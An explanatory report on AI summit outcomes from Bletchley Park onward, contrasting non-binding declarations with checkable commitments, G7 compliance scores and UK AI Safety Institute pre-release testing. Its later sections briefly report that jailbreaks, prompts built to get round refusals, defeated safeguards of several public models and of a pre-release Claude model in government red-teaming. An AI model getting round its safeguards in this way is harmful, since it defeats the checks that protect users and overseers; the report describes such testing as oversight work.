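# AI safety at international summits: declarations, implementation commitments and their results

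## How a declaration differs from an implementation commitment

An AI summit is a meeting where heads of government and ministers, usually joined by company executives and researchers, discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. The current series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Four summits have taken place, most recently in New Delhi, India. The Week's *Switzerland to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) gives the dates of the New Delhi summit as 16 to 20 February 2026. Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The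 United Arab Emirates will host the next in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

| Place | Date | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom |
| Seoul | May 2024 | South Korea |
| Paris | February 2025 | France |
| New Delhi | 16–20 February 2026 | India |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Switzerland |
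| United Arab Emirates | 2028 (planned) | United Arab Emirates |

A declaration is a joint statement of shared views or aims that assigns no specific action to a named party. In an implementation commitment, a named party promises to take a specific action, usually by a set date, and others can check whether it did. A single summit document often contains both, so it makes more sense to classify individual sentences than whole documents.

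### What a summit can produce

Heads of government can agree a leaders' declaration, which newspapers tend to treat as the result of the summit, and ministers can issue their own statement. A smaller group of governments can set up a working body that keeps meeting after the summit. Companies can sign pledges, and funders can promise money. The Seoul summit produced most of these. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) lists a declaration, a ministerial statement, a plan by ten nations and the EU for a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that evaluate advanced AI models), and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises by 16 technology companies.

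Almost none of the summit declarations and commitments are legally binding, and the governments involved want it that way. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) explains that the parties' intent decides whether an international text is binding. Lawyers presume that a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise, so governments that want a non-binding text have to signal it. They can say so in the text, frame it as recommendations or guidelines, or keep the wording so general that it offers no criterion for judging performance. The US State Department treats such general wording as a frequent sign that the parties did not intend to be bound.

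One reason for the preference is the time a serious treaty takes. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, note that the first international policy meeting on the ozone layer took place in 1977, eight years before governments adopted a convention, and that the American negotiating position had to clear nine departments and offices besides the State Department. A two-day summit, followed by another within a year or so, leaves little room for that process. The other reason is disagreement. Abbott and colleagues observe that governments turn to soft forms where they contest the norms and guard their autonomy, and Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, stress that states, firms and activists often prefer soft forms to precise and binding rules. The question of treaty law hardly arises for company pledges, because treaties are agreements between states.

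### Obligation, precision and delegation

"Non-binding" is a crude label, since it covers everything from a toast at dinner to a detailed inspection plan. Abbott and colleagues offer three finer measures of how law-like an arrangement is:

- **Obligation** is the degree to which a rule binds the parties legally, so that a breach opens the way to legal claims and remedies.
- **Precision** is the degree to which the rule defines, without ambiguity, the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
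- **Delegation** is the degree to which the parties have given third parties authority to implement, interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules.

Each is a matter of degree, and an agreement can be high on one and low on another. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on European security and human rights, is explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues place the Group of Seven (G7) in the bottom row of their table, which is low on all three measures, alongside spheres of influence and the balance of power. AI summits are a similar kind of meeting to the G7.

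Nearly every summit text scores low on obligation, so precision and delegation are more useful for telling the texts apart. At the low end of precision, the wording is so loose that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. This matters most when delegation is also weak, because without a court or agency to interpret a vague norm, the parties interpret it themselves. For example, if a company promises to act on "severe" risks and nobody else has the right to define "severe", the company decides when the promise applies. Delegation also has levels well below a court, such as monitoring with publicity or confidential monitoring, and the realistic differences between summit texts are at these levels.

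A more precise rule is not always more constraining. Abbott and colleagues cite an example from the legal scholar Fred Schauer. If drivers normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 40, that vague instruction slows them down more than a posted limit of 55.

### Five questions for a summit text

A reader can apply the three measures to any sentence in a summit document by asking five questions: who must act, what they must do, by when, who checks that they have done it, and what follows if they have not. Precision covers the first three questions, delegation covers the fourth, and delegation and obligation together cover the fifth.

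To take an invented example, a declaration might read, "We recognise the importance of testing advanced AI models before release and will work together towards common approaches." An implementation commitment on the same subject might read, "From 1 January 2028, each signatory company will give its national AI safety institute thirty days' access to every new frontier model before release, and each quarter the institutes will publish which models they received and which they did not."

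| Question | Declaratory sentence | Implementing sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the act? | "We", with no party singled out | Each signatory company; the institutes for the list |
| What is the act? | Working towards common approaches | Thirty days' access to each new frontier model |
| By when? | No date | Before every release from 1 January 2028 |
| Who checks it? | Nobody | The national institutes |
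| What follows if the party does not do it? | Nothing | The institute publishes the name of the missing model |

Neither sentence is legally binding, but they differ greatly in how clearly they can be broken. A government could satisfy the declaratory sentence with one workshop, or hold none and still maintain that it was working towards one. A company can plainly break the implementing sentence on a particular day.

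A company could still evade the invented implementing sentence by describing a new model as an update to an old one, or by offering the institute a chat window when the testers need the version without safeguards. The only penalty is publicity, which works on parties that care about their reputation. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a stricter test of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can require the party to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. The implementing sentence meets the first condition but does little to meet the other two. Rost compared six AI governance arrangements and judged the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories to have the weakest institutional design. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings, but asking the last two of the five questions about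 almost any company pledge reveals the same gap.

None of the five questions concerns the purpose of the act. Abbott and colleagues keep legal form strictly separate from content, and an implementation commitment likewise need not concern safety. A government's promise to spend a stated sum on data centres by 2030, or to train a stated number of civil servants to use AI, is fully an implementation commitment. It is also easier to check than a promise about model testing, because money and course certificates are simple to count. BAKOM describes the organisers' two announced priorities for Geneva as seizing the opportunities of AI for prosperity and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. A summit could achieve a great deal on the first priority, in investment or adoption, without reducing the risks of frontier models.

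### Compliance and additional effect

Even a well-drafted safety commitment can be signed but not carried out, or carried out without reducing risk. When the companies sign the implementing sentence above, they have only produced a document. A company acts on it by handing over a model for the institute to test. If the institute then finds a way to extract dangerous instructions from the model, and the company fixes the fault before release, a risk has fallen. The agreement may still not have caused the reduction, since the company's own testers might have found the same fault a week later.

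Accounts of summits easily confuse declarations, implementation commitments and results. Two terms help distinguish them. Compliance means doing what one promised, whether or not the promise changed anything. Additional effect means the part of a result that would not have happened without the agreement.

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, shows that countries can comply with a treaty that has little effect. For most of the history of the whaling treaties, governments set the total catch at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to take anyway. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas changed almost nothing and whale populations crashed. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, so actual compliance was lower than reported. When the Soviet economy collapsed, the Soviet Union's successor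 states met many of their environmental obligations without taking any action, because the factories had stopped operating.

A rule can also have a real effect when people fail to meet it. Most drivers exceed speed limits, yet when Montana replaced its daytime limit with a standard of "reasonable" speed, the share of motorists above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent. Los Angeles has failed for decades to meet American air quality standards, but its air has improved markedly over that time. So a shortfall by the signatories is not enough reason to dismiss a summit promise.

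A high rate of compliance with treaties may show only that governments promised what they would have done anyway. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with an imaginary school board member who wants to show that rehearsals are a waste of money. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has cut nothing. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals do not matter, overlooking that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have switched to easier pieces. Governments similarly choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating promises that they expect to break.

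Downs and colleagues define depth of cooperation as the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In their example, two countries have tariffs of 100 percent when they do not cooperate. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side responds to cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. No punishment, even a permanent end to cooperation, can sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

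The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues present is mixed, but much of it supports their argument. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and its successor allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. The deep arms cuts of the late Cold War and just after are evidence against their argument, because those agreements had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that much can be learned from those cuts, since the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

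Their target was the "managerial" school, which holds that states mostly keep their agreements and that the remedy for lapses is help and discussion rather than punishment. Chayes and Chayes had made the case three years earlier, and their article already contains the elements of a reply. They argue that what a state "would have done anyway" can change while an agreement is being prepared and negotiated, because the process forces officials to work out what their country wants. Afterward, bureaucracies follow the agreement by routine, because reweighing the pros and cons each time takes a lot of work. In their view, deliberate violation is rare, and most lapses come from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or the time that change takes. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half the member states had fully reported their consumption of the chemicals it covers,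 and experts found that the great majority of the others were developing countries without the technical means to do so.

Countries can also deliberately start with a weak agreement and strengthen it later. The 1985 ozone convention required its parties to do little more than cooperate on research and exchange information. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol set a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by the same date.

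The two camps read the ozone treaties in opposite ways, and counting kept and broken promises will not settle the disagreement. Chayes and Chayes themselves hold that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically. For AI, it probably makes sense to ask why a given promise might fail. If a company would lose money or its lead over a rival by keeping the promise, it has a real temptation to defect, and the warning from Downs and colleagues is more relevant. If a new government institute has missed a date because it lacks staff or because the test method does not exist yet, the managerial diagnosis fits better.

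The rules on oil discharges from tankers, which both sides cite as evidence, bear directly on how to draft a commitment. Between 1954 and 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. After 1978 the rules required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerialists credit the transparency of the new requirement, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that a port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. A duty to hand over a model by a set date resembles the ballast tank requirement because compliance is easy to check, while a duty to "develop AI responsibly" is much more like the discharge limit.

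Estimating a commitment's additional effect requires a baseline, an account of what would have happened without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation on the day of signature or a continuation of the existing trend, and they concede that both are crude. If a company was already giving a government institute access to its models before a summit, a pledge to do so adds little by either baseline, though it may make stopping harder. Comparing signatories with companies that did not sign is also an imperfect test, because companies volunteer for these pledges and those that do had probably planned to act already.

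### The case for declarations and the case against

A declaration always scores badly on the five questions, but it can still be useful, mainly for what it leads to. It can put a subject on the agenda of governments that had no policy on it and give them common terms. Abbott and colleagues note that even non-binding declarations can, over time, shape what states do and what they expect of each other, and so lead to customary law or harder agreements. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was aspirational, not very precise and weakly supported by institutions, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later turned parts of it into binding obligations. Chayes and Chayes go further and credit human rights agreements, including the non-binding Helsinki Final Act, with helping to set off the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and Eastern Europe.

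Declarations can also include rival states. The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, as the UK Government (2023) announced on the summit's opening day. Six months later, China attended the Seoul summit but did not join its declaration, according to Brookings, which could not fully establish why. If even a declaration that requires little can lose China, an agreement with inspections and penalties would presumably lose more countries. Downs and colleagues, who are critical of shallow agreements, observe that regimes with many members tend to cooperate only shallowly. They leave open whether states must sometimes choose between a demanding agreement and one with many members.

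General wording also ages well. Chayes and Chayes cite the North Atlantic Treaty as an agreement that has lasted on very general language, whereas a safety test written into a summit text in 2023 would have needed replacing well before 2026. A detailed list can also be read as allowing whatever it omits.

The first objection to declarations is that no conduct can breach a sufficiently vague text, so governments get credit for an agreement without giving anything up. Shared terms may also hide an unresolved disagreement. Chayes and Chayes write that negotiators who cannot settle an issue reach for "a formula that can mean what each party wants it to mean". Worse, a declaration may take the place of a more binding agreement, because ministers who have signed something are under less pressure to sign anything else. According to Downs and colleagues, members of the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement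 against marine pollution, reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping and provided no enforcement for the little that remained, and pollution increased. Soft agreements also do not become more binding by themselves. Abbott and colleagues note that the level of legalization in the whaling regime appears to have stayed largely constant over time.

Both cases rest on examples picked after the outcome was known, and for every human rights declaration that led to a covenant there are presumably many uncited ones that produced nothing further. Still, the argument from later effects supplies a test. If a declaration is worth having because of what it starts, someone should eventually turn its words into a duty with a named party and a deadline. That took two years for ozone and eighteen for human rights. New frontier models arrive within months of each other, so the ozone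 pace is the fairer comparison for the declarations that governments have signed since 2023.

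## AI principles before 2023, and how far governments kept earlier summit promises

The Group of Seven (G7), an annual meeting of the leaders of seven rich democracies and the European Union, took up AI well before the Bletchley Park summit. The leaders first discussed AI at Taormina, Italy, in 2017, according to the *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020), and made their first promises about it at Charlevoix, Quebec, in June 2018. The principles that followed over the next five years contained very little that a government could fail to do. Researchers have nevertheless scored how well governments kept some of these promises, and the scores are high.

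### Charlevoix and the OECD principles

The G7's *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) has twelve points, on subjects such as privacy, retraining, the role of women in AI, small firms and trade. Nine of the twelve open with "promote", "support" or "encourage", and none has a date. In the few phrases that concern safety, the leaders undertook to promote industry research on safety and assurance, foster initiatives on safety and transparency, and provide guidance on human intervention in AI decisions. Although the word "commit" appears at the top, the document is mostly a declaration, because it did not require anyone to test a model or publish anything.

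Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, counts 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix and classes 21 of them as dealing with risks. The list in Kirton's appendix has 23 entries, and Scott, in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, also gives 23. These commitments come from only twelve points, because Kirton and Scott both belong to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which counts each distinct promise in a sentence separately. A high count can therefore reflect long lists as much as ambition. For example, the undertaking to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalised individuals in AI counts as three commitments, and the first point, mostly about privacy and security, counts as five.

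In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted a Recommendation on AI. Under its five principles, AI should bring widely shared and sustainable benefits; respect human values and treat people fairly; be open to explanation; be safe, secure and robust; and have people who are accountable for it. The Recommendation also has guidelines for policymakers on research, investment, capacity building and international cooperation. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers endorse AI principles* records that on 8 and 9 June 2019, trade and digital ministers of the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Russia, endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD text. The G20 version is non-binding, and a government could endorse all five principles without changing anything it was doing. Its main achievement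 was to give a broad group of governments, including rivals, a shared vocabulary four years before the Bletchley summit. Safety is covered in one of the five principles, together with security and robustness.

G7 leaders then made almost no commitments on AI for four years. Kirton counts one at Biarritz in 2019, none in 2020, one at Cornwall in 2021 and none at Elmau in 2022. They continued to make digital commitments, of which Kirton counts 22 in 2019, 11 in 2021 and 23 in 2022. Some of the AI work moved to the Global Partnership on AI, a specialist body that Canada and France launched at the end of the Biarritz summit to bring together policymakers and experts from industry and universities. Canada soon promised 10 million Canadian dollars over five years for a centre in Montreal to support it.

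### How the G7 Research Group scores compliance

The G7 Research Group has published yearly reports since 1996 on whether members keep their summit promises. Volunteers write the reports, and politicians cite the results. In 2015 Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, quoted the group's compliance rates of about 80 percent for the G7 and 87 percent for Germany.

Each report covers about 20 commitments from a summit that may have produced several hundred. For each one, analysts give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or acting against the promise. They average the eight scores and convert the average, *s*, into a percentage:

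percentage = (*s* + 1) / 2 × 100

On a 2025 promise about the health effects of wildfires, for example, *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gave Italy, the United Kingdom and the European Union +1 for full compliance, and the other five members 0. The average is 3/8, which rounds to +0.38 and converts to 69 percent. A newspaper reader who saw "69 percent" would probably not guess that only three of the eight members had fully complied. The score would still be 50 percent if all eight had only made a start.

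The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) does not require strict causality, so a government that fulfils a commitment by chance can still count as complying. The compliance scores therefore tell us little about how much the commitments changed what governments did. The manual also calls for conscious new or altered effort, which is hard to reconcile with counting chance fulfilment.

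The choice of which commitments to assess may also push scores up. Analysts choose mainly for importance and balance, but they can also consider whether a member can comply within a year and whether reliable information is available. Another rule pushes scores down by giving a member −1 if analysts exhaust their sources and find no evidence either way.

### What the AI scores measured

Kirton reports average compliance of 92 percent on AI since 2018, against 78 percent for all subjects over the whole history of the G7, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together at summits. The 92 percent rests on four commitments, one each from Charlevoix, Biarritz, Cornwall and Hiroshima:

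(75 + 100 + 94 + 100) / 4 = 92.25

AI's 14-point lead over the 78 percent average is calculated correctly but misleading, because recent summits score higher than older ones on almost everything. *2021 G7 Cornwall Summit Final Compliance Report* (Kieffer and Regimbal 2022) gives all-subject averages of 83 percent for Charlevoix, 79 for Biarritz and 90 for Cornwall, and *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni 2024) gives 96 for Hiroshima. The average for those four summits is 87 percent, which cuts AI's lead to about five points, a small difference with only four data points. Scott also finds that compliance on digital subjects as a whole, including AI and quantum technology, averages 74 percent over 22 assessed commitments, although the member averages in the same article work out nearer 77. On that larger sample, governments kept their technology promises no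 better than their other promises.

| Summit | AI commitments | What the assessed AI commitment asked for | AI score | All subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 23 or 24 | Promote reskilling programmes | 75% | 83% |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | Explore ways to share research and best practices | 100% | 79% |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | Rally partners around a human-centric approach to AI | 94% | 90% |
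| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | Have ministers set up talks on generative AI | 100% | 96% |
| Apulia 2024 | 25 | Ensure AI fosters equal opportunities at work | 94% | 92% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 47 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% | 80% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 47 | Adopt AI for energy systems and supply chains | 88% | 80% |

None of these commitments dealt with frontier safety. The Charlevoix one concerned skills for new jobs, especially for women and underrepresented groups. At Biarritz the leaders promised to "continue to explore ways" to advance their work on AI, share research and bring international initiatives together. Byrd's report divided the Biarritz promise into four parts, which were exploring ways to understand AI better, to share results, to share best practices, and to support international best practices. Members earned full marks for acting on any three, and all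 eight did so. Any government with an AI research budget and an OECD delegation would probably have met this standard.

The Cornwall commitment looked forward to a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI in Paris that November. The Hiroshima commitment is the best drafted of the set because it named a responsible party, an action and a date. Leaders told their ministers to establish a working group, the Hiroshima AI Process, for discussions on generative AI by the end of 2023. The ministers did so, and by 30 October the leaders had welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, according to the G7's *Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework*. The score reflects only that the discussions began, not whether companies followed the code.

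Three of the four scores also come from outside the group's regular reports. Kieffer and Regimbal assessed 22 commitments from Cornwall, and Hazra and Bisagni assessed 20 from Hiroshima, but neither set includes any on AI. *2018 G7 Charlevoix Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) covers 20 commitments, none of them from the AI vision. Readers can check which members fell short and what counted as compliance for Biarritz, but not for the other three summits, because Kirton gives only their average scores.

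The G20 has a similar record. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) assessed how well members had kept a promise to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". China, India and most G7 countries received full marks.

### The 2024 and 2025 promises

AI was again prominent on the leaders' agenda at the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, with 25 commitments by Kirton's count, which includes the launch of an action plan on AI at work twice. Kirton's table has no compliance score for that year, but *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) had already assessed one of the 25, a promise to ensure that AI "fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities in the world of work". Seven members received +1 and France 0, which works out to 94 percent compliance.

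Full compliance required four "strong" actions, such as funding research on how AI will change work or adding AI to school lessons. Weak actions included attending meetings and verbally affirming support. A member with four weak actions and no strong ones could still receive a 0, which equals 50% on the percentage scale.

The annual report did not assess another Apulia commitment that was much closer to frontier safety. In it, the leaders promised to deepen coordination between their AI institutes and offices, work towards a shared understanding of risk management and advance international standards.

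At the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the emphasis moved to the benefits of AI. Kirton's paper gives 47 commitments in the leaders' AI statement, but later refers to eight "of the 49 (17%)" as recognising risks. The 49 appears to be a slip, since eight is 17 percent of 47 and 16 percent of 49. The paper's appended list has 48 entries, but one is marked as a commitment by Canada alone, and leaving it out gives 47. Scott's figure for the AI share, just over 67 percent of 70 technology commitments, also comes to 47. The chair's summary added one more commitment on AI, for a summit total of 48.

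Risks featured in 88 percent of the AI commitments at Charlevoix and 17 percent at Kananaskis. The eight Kananaskis commitments that featured risks concern matters such as privacy, intellectual property, workers and the environmental harm from AI. None mentions evaluating advanced models.

Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's final report of June 2026 covers two Kananaskis commitments that are plainly about AI. The first is to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt it, and Japan and the United States complied only partly. The second is to use AI for secure and affordable energy systems and supply chains, with partial compliance from Japan and the United Kingdom. Both commitments scored 88 percent, up from 75 and 81 percent in December 2025 in their *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2026). A third commitment from the AI statement, on closing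 digital divides, scored 94 percent, although its text does not mention AI.

Adding the Apulia score and the two Kananaskis scores to Kirton's four gives an average of 91 percent across seven commitments, little different from the average of Kirton's four alone.

The lowest score at Kananaskis, 31 percent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. Promises to "promote" investment in quantum technology and to take actions that "support" biodiversity scored 100 percent. This fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that high compliance may only show how little governments promised. But precise promises can also be kept when leaders want the result and have the means to deliver it. At Cornwall, members committed to share at least 870 million vaccine doses within a year, and all eight received full marks.

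### The Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits are a more demanding comparison because their promises addressed a physical danger and some of the results can be measured. In April 2009 President Barack Obama set a goal of securing all the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years, to keep it from terrorists. Leaders or senior officials from around 50 countries met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

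Each summit issued a non-binding communiqué that every participant could accept, and states made more specific promises separately. Individual states pledged, for example, to give up their highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, or to convert a research reactor to safer fuel. From 2012, groups of states also offered joint pledges known as "gift baskets". In the most ambitious, 35 countries agreed at The Hague to meet the aims of international nuclear security guidelines and to accept periodic peer reviews. States could stay out of a gift basket without blocking it, so these pledges could go further than the most reluctant participant would accept.

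The Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, two American organisations, counted 67 national pledges from the 2010 Nuclear Security Summit and judged in 2012 that states had carried out about 80 percent of them. In 2016 the White House said that states had made more than 260 pledges at the first three summits and implemented nearly three-quarters. The second count came from the host government, and both relied heavily on states' own reports. Removals of nuclear material are easier to verify. Obama told the last summit that countries had removed or secured all the highly enriched uranium and plutonium at more than 50 facilities in 30 countries. He said this came to over 3.8 tons, enough for about 150 weapons.

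It is less clear how much of this the summits caused. Specialists generally credit them with speeding up removals more than with starting them. The US Department of Energy had run a dedicated removal programme since 2004, and Chile shipped out its last highly enriched uranium in March 2010, a month before the first summit. Ukraine is better evidence that the summits did more than speed up existing plans. It had resisted giving up its material for years, then pledged to do so at the 2010 summit and finished in March 2012, just before the second one. Leaders who expected to meet again in two years had a reason to carry out their pledges. The summits dealt mainly with civilian material, although most of the world's weapons-usable stock is military.

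The nuclear pledges had a lower completion rate than the 92 percent Kirton reports for AI, although the figures are not strictly comparable because the G7 scale gives half marks for partial compliance. Yet countries emptied storage sites under the nuclear pledges, while they met the AI commitments mostly by funding training, sharing research and holding meetings. AI summits could copy the nuclear format fairly easily, with each government or company bringing a specific pledge and reporting on it at the next summit. But the results would not last as long, because a safety test of one AI model has to be repeated for its successor a few months later, while uranium that has left a country usually does not return.

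## Bletchley Park, November 2023: a declaration, a testing agreement and a scientific report

The Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 produced three texts. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU joined the Bletchley Declaration, which assigned no specific tasks. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and ten companies backed a statement on testing AI models for safety, and the countries present agreed to support a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI. Both texts from the second day led to work that continued into 2026.

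### The Bletchley Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, plus some narrow systems that could cause harm. It attributes the risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control", meaning systems that do not do what people intend. The countries were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that the companies building them have a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe.

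The countries that accepted this wording in 2023 included China, India and Saudi Arabia as well as the United States, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The G7's Charlevoix vision of 2018 contained nothing similar.

The countries set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and each developing its own policies on matters such as company transparency, tools for testing models and expertise inside government. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

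Judged by the five questions, this text is almost entirely a declaration. Nearly all of its undertakings fall to a collective "we", nobody checks whether they are carried out, and a country faces no consequences for doing nothing. The only date is in a hope to meet again in 2024, which the countries did in Seoul that May. The qualifiers "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times. The most significant use is in the countries' resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, because a government that decided no action was appropriate would not have broken the agreement.

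The testing statement and the terms of the scientific report are somewhat firmer.

| Question | Declaration | Testing statement | Scientific report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the act? | "We", with no country singled out | Governments and developers in general; the UK for its new institute | A named chair, with the UK as secretariat |
| What is the act? | Understand the risks and develop national policies | Work together on testing; the UK builds an evaluation process | Summarise existing research on frontier AI |
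| By when? | No date | No date, except that the UK must be ready for models released in 2024 | Before the next summit |
| Who checks it? | Nobody | Nobody | Anyone, since the report is public |
| What follows if the party does not do it? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### The statement on safety testing

Only ten countries and the EU joined the testing agreement, which the British chair recorded in *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and 16 other countries that had joined the Declaration a day earlier did not join. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

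The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models for risks to national security, safety and society. They agreed that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure outsiders evaluate frontier models. They planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", to share results when it was safe, and to work towards common methods.

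The UK Government presented this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the world should not rely on companies "to mark their own homework". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports the remark and describes the agreement as non-binding. UKTN (2023), a British technology news site, reported on the day that it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding.

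The wording points clearly to a voluntary agreement, and it contains no promise by any company to hand over a model. It also lacks details that a tester would need. The participants set no threshold of computing power or capability to define which models they meant. They did not say how long before release testers should receive a model, so a company could offer one the evening before its launch. They also did not agree what access testers should have or what should happen if a test went badly.

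The statement gave each government a role in testing models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with others "as appropriate", and this division became important in 2026. Eight of the ten companies were American, and the other two were Google DeepMind in London and Mistral AI in Paris. Governments elsewhere kept the right to protect their own citizens from models used on their territory, but the statement gave the UK no special claim to see an American model early.

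The UK made the most definite commitment by launching the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute's first task was to build an evaluation process in time for the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

### What the UK institute received

In June 2023, five months before the summit, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety, according to TNW's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). It was already unclear what they would share. At Bletchley, Sunak claimed "privileged access" to the technology of all the companies attending.

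By February 2024 the companies and the institute disagreed about what the testing agreement meant. China Daily, citing the Financial Times, reported that people close to the companies stressed that the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a release because of the institute's tests. The companies also wanted the institute to work faster. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied that companies had agreed that governments should test models before release, and that the institute was putting this into practice. Both accounts fit the Bletchley text, since a company can accept that governments should test its model and still ignore the results.

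The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) did get some early access. It reported in 2024 that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and that the leading companies had engaged with its pre-release testing "following the testing agreement at Bletchley". In November 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) gave a total of 16 models, including one from OpenAI. That total is an unreliable measure of early access because the institute also tests models already on the market. In April 2024, for example, it found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, defeated the safeguards of several public language models.

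The UK and US institutes published the results of their first joint pre-deployment test in November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October release, examining its biological and cyber capabilities, its software and AI development skills, and its safeguards. The American testers got around the built-in safeguards in most cases. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. The institutes described the findings as preliminary and did not judge whether either model was safe to release, and both companies released their models.

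Outsiders cannot work out how many models the UK has missed, because even the simplest check on compliance, a list of new models showing which ones the institute received, is not public. A member asked in Parliament about early access to the latest models of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, noting that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3. In a written answer in January 2026, recorded on Parallel Parliament's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities.

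### A published test: Claude Mythos Preview

The UK institute's examination of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 illustrates what such a test can and cannot do. Anthropic had announced the model but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement.

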